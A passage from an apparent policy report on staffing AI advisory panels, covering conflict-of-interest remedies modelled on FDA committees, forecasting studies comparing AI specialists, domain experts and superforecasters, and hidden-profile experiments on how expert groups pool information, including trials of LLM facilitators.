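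The appeals court had not ruled by 10 November, according to thevaccinecourt's *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026). The committee has not met since December 2025, and its next scheduled meeting is in February 2027. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) reports that Kennedy has not seated replacements, though nominations are open. Meanwhile, private insurers don't have to cover a flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August. A 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026).

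If Murphy's approach survives, US courts will be less deferential about committee balance than GAO found them to be in 2004. The approach would still be hard to use against an AI committee, because Murphy relied on a charter that described the necessary expertise. The law behind the National AI Advisory Committee is so vague that a judge could hardly find a famous executive unqualified under it. Murphy also relied on the vaccine committee's written plan for balancing its membership, and federal rules have not required agencies to write such plans since December 2025.

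### Disclosure, recusal, non-voting seats and witnesses

An appointing authority doesn't have to choose between giving a conflicted expert a full vote and keeping them out.

The mildest remedy is **disclosure**. In January 2002 the FDA began to require details of each tie at meetings about specific products, including its type, its value and whether it was with the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members gave these details at least 94% of the time, but the share of members with ties hardly changed, and neither did the number the agency excluded. Members also mostly stopped giving details that the rules didn't require. They named the competitor in 54% of such cases before the change and in 1% afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the agency still praised the study as proof that the policy was working.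 The public did learn more, but nobody showed that votes became less biased.

**Recusal**, in which a member steps out of a particular decision, can remove the knowledge that the decision needs. When an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, it had no cardiologist, partly because the only one on the committee had a conflict of interest. A narrower form lets members take part but bars them from voting on certain sections. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* lists the sections on which each of its writers could not vote. The vice-chair, who had interests in two medical companies and research ties to two others, gave up her vote on six subsections but kept it on the rest.

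Recusal can also cover non-financial interests. For its 2017 cancer guidelines, the Japan Esophageal Society barred members from voting if they had written a paper the guidelines relied on (*Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society*). An AI panel could similarly have an evaluator explain how her own benchmark works and what it misses, then let other members decide how much to rely on it.

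A non-voting seat lets an expert speak throughout a meeting without adding to the vote count. FDA committees usually have one for industry. Lurie and colleagues left these industry members out of their analysis, so the study can't show how much they influence the other members. If people with ties were swaying everyone else, committees with more of them should have been more favorable to drugs. The study found no such relationship, which is an indirect clue that they weren't, but with so few meetings it could easily have missed a small effect.

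The last option is to hear company experts as **witnesses**. Drug companies already present their own evidence to FDA committees, and everyone knows whom the presenters work for. Speakers with less obvious ties are the problem. Of 771 members of the public who spoke at the meetings in Lurie's study, 37% disclosed a financial tie, a higher rate than among the voting members, and 41% made no statement about ties. Companies flew speakers in on 47 occasions, and at least 32 testimonies came from patient groups that acknowledged money from an affected company. In a later count that Prasad describes, 31 of 103 speakers at the FDA's cancer drug committee reported ties to the company seeking approval.

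The problem extends to members who are supposed to represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties than to its scientists' ties. An AI panel that hears witnesses should therefore ask civil society groups and academics, as well as engineers, who pays them.

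When a panel is assessing a frontier company's model, appearing as a witness is probably the best of these options for a builder who still works there. The builder can answer the panel's questions without taking part in its conclusion. But the members may not know what to ask, which is also a risk with the industry council proposed for the UN panel. A non-voting seat would suit longer work, such as designing a test.

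### Fewer companies and fewer experts without ties

The drug industry has many companies, and a regulator that rejects one cardiologist can usually find another. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI systems, and nearly everyone who has done that work has been employed by one of them. An independence rule that covers past employment as well as current ties therefore excludes almost everyone with that experience. The EU filled 60 seats while banning current ties, so experts without such ties do exist, but most of those it found were academics.

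The small number of frontier developers also affects recusal. Suppose a 20-member panel includes six people who have worked for frontier developers, two from each of three companies. If the panel considers one company's model, two of them must recuse themselves, leaving four who understand how such models are trained. But all six must step aside when the panel considers rules for all frontier developers, and it then probably loses everyone who has trained a frontier model. For general questions, a panel would do better to let such people take part, publish their ties and limit how many of them vote.

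AI panels also have less evidence to review than FDA committees do. A drug company must submit its trial results to get approval, and FDA staff check them before the committee meets. Where AI developers choose what to disclose, a panel relies more on members who can tell what is missing, so it loses more by excluding people who build AI systems. A biased member can also do more harm on such a panel, because colleagues have less independent evidence to correct them.

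AI panels could at least let researchers measure how members' ties affect their advice. The FDA studies needed records of each member's interests and votes. The UN's AI panel has not published its members' individual interests, so nobody could do a similar study of its work.

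## Forecasting studies: how AI specialists and domain experts compare when results can be checked

The studies of FDA committees measured which way members leaned, but not who turned out to be right. When an engineer and a biologist both make numerical forecasts of the same event, anyone can later check who came closer. Several forecasting studies also include superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects but usually no special knowledge of the one being forecast.

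Some of the questions are about what an AI system will be able to do, such as how it will score on a maths test next year. Others are about its effects, such as how many radiologists hospitals will employ. Advisory bodies have to judge both, and a person who is good at judging one may be poor at judging the other.

### Biologists on AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, to collect forecasts of how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than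 100,000 deaths in 2028.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of specialist knowledge, and the superforecasters answered similarly. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

So people who knew the test's subject well were wrong by about five years or more on when AI would match them. The study had no separate group of AI specialists, so it can't show whether those specialists would have come closer.

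This mistake about capability also affected the estimate of risk. Suppose one expert gave both median answers, and let *p* be the chance that this expert gave to AI reaching the virologists' level by early 2026. The 0.3% is then an average of the risk with and without such an AI:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *r* is the risk if AI falls short. It can't be negative, so *p* can't be more than 20%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the expert's figures implied a risk near 1.5%, five times the headline estimate of 0.3%. A minister who had read only the headline estimate would have relied on too low a number because the expert had misjudged AI, even if the expert understood epidemics perfectly.

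But later forecasts didn't move that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the threshold. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, under a slightly wider definition that included very costly outbreaks. Many may not have heard about o3, or they may have thought a knowledge test mattered less than the first group had. Either way, an advisory body can't assume that experts will change their forecasts in response to events they said would change them.

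The first group also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In one scenario with much more capable AI, the median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This estimate of how much safeguards would help is probably more useful to a government than the overall risk estimate, and it draws on what biologists know, but nobody can check it against an outcome yet.

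### Economists, machine-learning experts and coding tools

A trial of AI coding tools came closer to comparing specialists directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 software developers were recruited to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks in advance and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one.

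The team, from METR, also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier companies. Everyone expected AI to save time:

| Group | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, predicted | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicted | 38% less |
| The developers, predicted | 24% less |
| The developers, looking back afterwards | 20% less |
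| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts were closer to the actual result than the outside experts' were, but they also got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after weeks of using the tools. They misjudged only how AI would affect their work. They knew the work itself well enough that their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

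Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes that an outsider could easily miss. The developers knew the code so well that AI had little to add, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. Both groups of outside experts had received a description of the projects but seem not to have realised how much these details mattered. The result applies to experienced developers working on familiar code, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other kinds of programming.

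It also applies to early 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are very uncertain. The true effect could be anywhere from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

The true savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study in case the coin toss barred them from using it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who would rather use AI. It considers the new figures unreliable and is redesigning the study.

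The machine-learning experts' prediction of 38% is at the very edge of the range for the returning developers. The experts may have correctly predicted where the tools were heading but misjudged how soon they would get there. Misjudging the timing is a smaller mistake than being permanently wrong about the direction, but it would still mislead a ministry planning this year's staffing.

Developers' own reports give much higher figures. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group surveyed, probably because knowing how wrong such estimates had been before made them more careful, although they might have overcorrected.

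Even an accurate measure of one person's speed leaves out the extra work and problems that fall on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and the rate of incidents all grew several times faster than those gains. A manager of such teams might be more likely to ask about review time than an engineer who builds the model.

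### The 2022 tournament

The institute had compared domain experts and superforecasters on a larger scale in 2022, when 169 of them predicted developments in AI, climate technology, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and on all four AI did better than either group expected:

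| AI result that occurred | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

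The AI experts gave these results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, though they still thought each one unlikely.

In climate technology, domain experts made less accurate forecasts than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

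In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but only AI moved quickly, while the climate technologies did not. The AI experts' advantage may have come from optimism about their own subject that happened to be correct. Two fields are too few to rule that out. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Forecasts since 2025

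The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public every month. Its members have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

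Experts and superforecasters on the panel mostly agree. Where they differed in 2025, experts tended to predict more progress, but by spring 2026 they no longer always did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups also predicted that AI would manage tasks of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a result of just over three hours while the survey was still open.

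*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these groups with the leaders of AI companies. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months generally happened in six to 18 months. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, says he underestimated progress too.

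The company leaders have predicted better than their financial interest in optimism would suggest. Unlike other forecasters, they see models before release and decide what their companies will build next, so some of their predictions are plans. This supports the argument that people inside the companies know useful things. But leaders often predict in interviews, without a precise test, so whoever scores them has to decide what counts as correct. Surveys like LEAP define the criteria before forecasters answer.

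Published AI researchers made much larger errors when forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had presented work at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of those, with a computer-checked proof found by AI agents. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An appointing authority that treated conference papers as proof of expertise would have found most of the first group well qualified, but their expertise was in AI research rather than in predicting the progress of frontier systems.

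A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people close to the field about both capabilities and effects. Most of its 421 forecasters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts, made around the start of 2025, for the end of the year:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
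|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were fairly close on most of the benchmarks, but expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

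AI specialists underestimated both revenue and risk, so they do not always exaggerate AI's effects. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known mistake by an AI specialist about another profession concerns radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. The Townhall opinion article *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. The past ten years are better evidence than this projection,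 which is itself a long-range forecast.

In a June 2026 interview Hinton gave two reasons for the error. The first is economic. A large part of the cost of a scan is paying someone to interpret it, so when AI helps radiologists work faster, scans become cheaper and doctors order more of them. The number of radiologists a hospital needs is roughly

number of scans ÷ scans each radiologist can read

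Suppose AI lets each radiologist at a hospital read 30% more scans, and cheaper scans raise demand by 50%. The hospital then needs 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 15% more radiologists. If demand rises by only 10%, it needs about 15% fewer. No one can predict which will happen just from knowing how well the software reads a scan.

The second reason is that Hinton was thinking of one radiologist, a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people, and he mistook that task for the whole job. A radiologist could have corrected this mistake in a few minutes.

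Townhall uses the story to argue against regulating AI based on uncertain predictions. The story is at least as good an argument for asking people in a profession before predicting its future. But it is a single case, and people remember it because the prediction failed so publicly. It also includes no forecast by radiologists, who might have made the opposite mistake of assuming that computers could never read scans.

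### Does each kind of expert do better on its own ground?

These cases suggest that AI specialists are better at predicting what systems will be able to do, and domain experts are better at predicting the practical consequences. The evidence for the first claim is fair. AI experts beat superforecasters on the 2022 benchmarks, the AI Digest forecasters were mostly close, and company leaders were the closest in Todd's comparison. The exceptions are the published researchers who chose 2054 and the LEAP experts who fell behind the superforecasters on longer software tasks. Being close to current frontier work seems to help more than belonging to the field of AI.

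Much less evidence supports the second half. In the coding trial, economists forecast the result no better than machine-learning experts, even though the effect of tools on work is an economic question. The developers, who knew the work best, came closer but still got the direction wrong.

The clearest counterexample is the laboratory trial in which access to a model did not significantly help novices. Parry and colleagues asked virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters to predict its result. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would finish the whole sequence of tasks.

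| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The virologists did worst. Their main error was to expect 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differed by ten percentage points and the superforecasters' by eight, so the two groups were about equally wrong about what AI would add.

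The study included only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and everyone else could be partly chance (p = 0.065 for the group with AI and 0.179 for the group without). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the draws. That is suggestive, but not enough reason for a government to drop virologists from a panel.

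Computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals also showed no systematic differences in their LEAP forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Perhaps they all read the same news about AI. Or, because LEAP's members are chosen for their knowledge of AI, its economists may already think much as computer scientists do.

Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Members of all the groups made this forecast, so its success so far is no reason to prefer economists.

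The available evidence gives a panel good reason to want someone close to frontier systems when it needs to know what AI will soon be able to do. There is weaker reason to expect domain experts to forecast the effects accurately. Domain experts are more useful for supplying facts a forecast depends on, such as what a radiologist does all day or how many people review each change to a program.

### Practice, selection and rewards

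Some of the differences between groups may have little to do with what they know about AI or biology, because forecasting is partly a skill of its own. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the columnist Tim Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for years and reported in 2005 that they were about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Superforecasters do much better. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

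This skill could explain the laboratory result. Of the 15 people who predicted that trial best, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. A practised forecaster starts by asking how often beginners succeed at anything difficult. But the same habit may explain why superforecasters did badly at predicting AI benchmark results, since forecasts based on past rates of change will be too low when progress speeds up.

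Some of the corrections are simple enough to teach in an afternoon. Todd says he made early mistakes because he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that continued the current trend. A domain expert who learned to apply that rule might forecast capabilities about as well as many AI specialists.

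AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. People with such views are more likely to answer a survey about AI. In this case they were about as accurate as the forecasters who expected such machines later, so their strong views don't seem to have helped or harmed accuracy much. A panel of volunteers has the same selection problem, since the people who apply may hold stronger opinions than those who don't.

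Rewards for accuracy were small. METR paid most of its outside experts according to this formula, where *x* is the measured ratio of working times and *g* is the expert's guess:

$50 × (1 − (*x* − *g*)²), but never less than zero

An expert whose guess was off by 0.1 lost only 50 cents, which gave experts little reason to spend hours on the question. Reputation can also affect public predictions. A company leader may want to impress investors, and a professor may fear looking foolish more than being too cautious. Surveys that keep individual answers private reduce these pressures, but they also prevent an appointing authority from using those answers to choose members.

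### What accurate forecasts say about an advisory report

Besides making predictions, a good advisory report explains what the evidence supports and what could change the conclusion, and it may compare policy options. Someone can make a correct forecast for a bad reason, and the next forecast based on that reason may fail.

Most policy questions are also conditional. A ministry wants to know how many people will lose their jobs to AI, but also how many would keep them if it paid for retraining. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that conditional questions are harder than unconditional ones, because even a correct answer to "what happens if we do this?" may reflect the circumstances in which governments act rather than the effect of acting. If countries pay for retraining mainly when layoffs are coming, retraining will coincide with high unemployment without having caused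 it. An economist who can separate the effect of retraining from the circumstances that prompted it could improve a report without being a good forecaster.

For rare disasters, checking forecasts against outcomes does little to show which expert is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The first is then giving a 99.7% chance that 2028 passes without one, and the second a 98.5% chance. If none occurs, the result favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.01. If the risks stayed constant, it would take about 130 years without such an epidemic to favour the first expert by five to one.

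In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run forecasting accuracy and their views of long-term risks were all close to zero. A panel member who correctly predicted next year's benchmark scores has therefore not earned extra trust on whether AI could cause a catastrophe by 2100.

Other questions are hard to score because their answers depend on opinion. LEAP asked its members to predict how the panel itself would judge the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute changed how it had reported the answers after criticism, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A government that quotes such a number should check whether it is the probability of an event or the share of experts expected to say the event has happened.

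Governments also have less need to appoint people for their forecasting skill alone. By July 2026 the best AI forecasting systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's continuing test, and an official can consult an AI system in minutes. These systems may be weaker on conditional questions, since the institute had found about a year earlier that AI did much worse on those than on ordinary ones. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the harder problem may now be how to use accurate forecasts in a decision. A panel needs people who understand both the decision and the technology to solve that problem.

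Forecasts would still make a report easier to check. Before any discussion, members could each write down probabilities for a few questions whose answers will be known by a set date, and the report could print the median and range. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, and a panel can calculate a median without its members agreeing. Harford adds that, in research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, taking part in forecasting contests made people less politically polarised, which might help a divided panel even if its forecasts were poor.

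The records could also help with later appointments. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts, and candidates for AI panels rarely have one that an official can interpret. Members of the EU and UN panels serve for two or three years, so questions about benchmarks, company revenue or the hiring of radiologists would have answers before reappointment decisions.

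## Experiments on how groups of different specialists share what they know

An engineer and a radiologist can sit on the same panel without either learning what the other knows. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. They divide the facts among a group's members so that each person's share favors a poor option, and the members have to combine their facts to see which option is best.

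### Students choosing a president

The design comes from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four university students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 features. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral features, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

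In 18 of the groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read about all four of A's bad features but only two of its eight good ones, with a different two for each member. Together, the four students still had all the facts, and the researchers had warned them that they might know different things. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

In some of the 38 groups, the descriptions made B look best to most members. Discussion made matters worse in these groups, as the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus suggest this happened because people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like, and because a fact that four people know has four chances of being mentioned.

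In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report from the same analysis that decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of its members' unique information a group brought out, a large effect for this kind of research, but only at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on unique information. This suggests that a panel gains more from hearing every private fact once than from discussing a few of them at length, though a correlation can't prove it.

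The problem has also been found outside experiments with students and invented candidates. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on group decisions in children's heart care, cites a study in which clinical teams were more likely to misdiagnose a case when members held different facts about it.

### Four people and a scan-reading tool

Suppose an AI engineer, an evaluator, a radiologist and a hospital manager must advise on whether a hospital should buy a tool that reads chest scans. All four know two facts in its favour: it found 90% of cancers in the developer's test, and it halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan. Each also knows one fact that the others don't.

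| Member | What only this person knows | Points for and against, as this member sees them |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | The tool misses more cancers on scans from one make of scanner | 2 to 1 |
| Evaluator | Some of the test scans were also in the training set | 2 to 1 |
| Radiologist | In screening, about 11 flags in 12 would be false | 2 to 1 |
| Hospital manager | The hospital has just ordered scanners of that make | 2 to 0 |

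If they vote immediately, they recommend the tool by four votes to none, but sharing everything they know first would give them three objections and two points in favour. The evaluator's fact also makes the 90% figure doubtful. Counting points is crude because some matter more than others, but here it is enough to show that the vote went wrong.

Now suppose each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. The chance that somebody mentions a fact known to *n* people is

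1 − 0.5ⁿ

If each of four members independently has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 94% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact known to only one. If each member holds one fact the others don't know, the chance that all four of these facts come up is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The manager's fact is the most likely to go unmentioned, because an order for new scanners seems unrelated to AI until someone hears that the tool works badly on that make. The engineer may assume that the hospital uses one of the other makes. Either could solve the problem with one question, but the engineer would have to know enough about hospitals to ask which scanners this one will be using next year. Collins and Evans thought at least one side needed this kind of interactional expertise.

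A more sophisticated voting method doesn't help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each would say "guilty", so any method that only combines their verdicts will produce "guilty", however it weights them. They could reach the right answer only by sharing the evidence.

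### Telling the group who knows what

One remedy is to tell everyone each member's area of expertise before discussion starts. Stasser and colleagues tested this in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995) by assigning expert roles to members. Nicholson and colleagues list it among the measures that improved both information exchange and the final decision.

In an experiment summarised on Social Science Space (2013), one member of each group had more information than the others about a fictional company. Groups discussed unique facts much more thoroughly when most members knew which member was better informed than when half or fewer did. This suggests that most members of an advisory body, not only the chair, need to know who has which expertise.

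AI panels usually publish short biographies, but a biologist who reads "professor of computer science" can't tell whether to ask that person about training data or about robots. It would be more useful to list what each member has worked on and which questions they can answer. For the scan tool, the manager's entry might read "knows what equipment the hospital has and plans to buy", which would give the engineer a reason to ask the manager about it.

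Merely urging people to share information has a poor record. Stasser and Titus's warning didn't prevent the failure to share, and neither did a written reminder in a much larger recent experiment, described below. Nicholson and colleagues also cite research in which making a group answerable to an outside audience improved neither its exchange of information nor its decisions. This suggests that publishing a panel's advice may not by itself make members pool what they know.

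### Collecting facts before verdicts

It seems sensible to have every member write down a judgement before the meeting, so that a confident speaker can't sway the rest. But the panel shouldn't start by reading these judgements out. In Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, some participants received invented information about which option their colleagues preferred. Only 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who heard nothing about preferences. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts first and 7% if they began with preferences. People who knew what the others preferred paid less attention to the facts.

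In the scan example, all four members would have written "buy it". If the chair had read those answers out, the meeting might have ended in five minutes.

A panel can avoid this by asking each member for two documents. The first lists the relevant facts, including any that only that member is likely to know, and the secretariat circulates the combined list. The second gives a verdict and a level of confidence, and the secretariat keeps it sealed until the panel has gone through the facts. Members then write a new verdict, which can be compared with the sealed one. The sealed verdicts still record what members thought before anyone influenced them.

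The Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert opinions, needs similar care. Experts answer anonymously in writing, a coordinator sends round a summary, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity protects a junior evaluator from the influence of a famous professor. But if the summary contains only the average answer, the experts learn which way the group leans but not why, much as with the invented preferences in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiment. The coordinator should therefore include the experts' reasons in the summary.

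Nicholson and colleagues report that groups made better decisions when they had to rank every option rather than just pick one. In their own experiments, they asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why. This improved both information exchange and decisions in a hiring task. If asked why the scan tool had failed after a year, the manager might well have thought of the new scanners.

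The evidence on disagreement is more mixed. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if half the members started out leaning towards B and half towards C, because they would have something to argue about, but these groups did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* and found that groups whose members disagreed at the start solved the problem more often than groups that agreed on a wrong answer. Staged disagreement works less well. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, giving each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts but didn't improve the decision. In another, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

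### AI facilitators

An AI system can follow a written discussion and prompt the participants. Two recent experiments had different results on whether this improves decisions.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Some groups had a language model, GPT-4o, as a facilitator that prompted quiet members to share what they knew and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. In 61% of these groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without help.

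Yet only 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without any help, 30% with a human facilitator and 21% with a written reminder to share everything. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the AI-assisted groups had counted the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Many groups had therefore mentioned enough information to choose correctly but failed to use it. They seemed to give more weight to facts about the city that most members had liked from the start than to facts about the best one.

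Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three choosing a candidate for a university post. The share that reached the right answer rose from 32.6% without a facilitator to 56.5% with GPT-5 as facilitator. Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't have steered people towards the answer.

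Several differences might explain the gap between the two experiments. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds, whereas GPT-5 sent one only when it judged that it would help, and argued for an alternative if people agreed too quickly. The second task was also easier in one respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, while in the first task everyone's information pointed to the same wrong city. Finally, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading the third member when the other two had already found the answer.

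Both experiments used strangers recruited online rather than specialists. Engineers and doctors may share more, because they expect to know different things, or less, because they use different terms. A government could test this by giving each specialist a true fact from their own field and seeing whether it appears in the group's report. In the meantime, Alsobay's result is a good reason for a panel to keep a written table of points for and against each option, and to check its conclusion against the table before finishing.

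### Equal weight for unequal competence

Members who have shared all their facts may still disagree, and must then decide whose judgement counts for more. People are bad at this. Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) asked pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China to make visual judgements together, and compared the weight they gave each other's opinions with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. Partners treated each other as nearly equal however much their abilities differed. This held even when the researchers told them about the gap or paid them for being right as a pair.

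*Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to spread responsibility for a hard decision. Both motives seem likely on a government panel.

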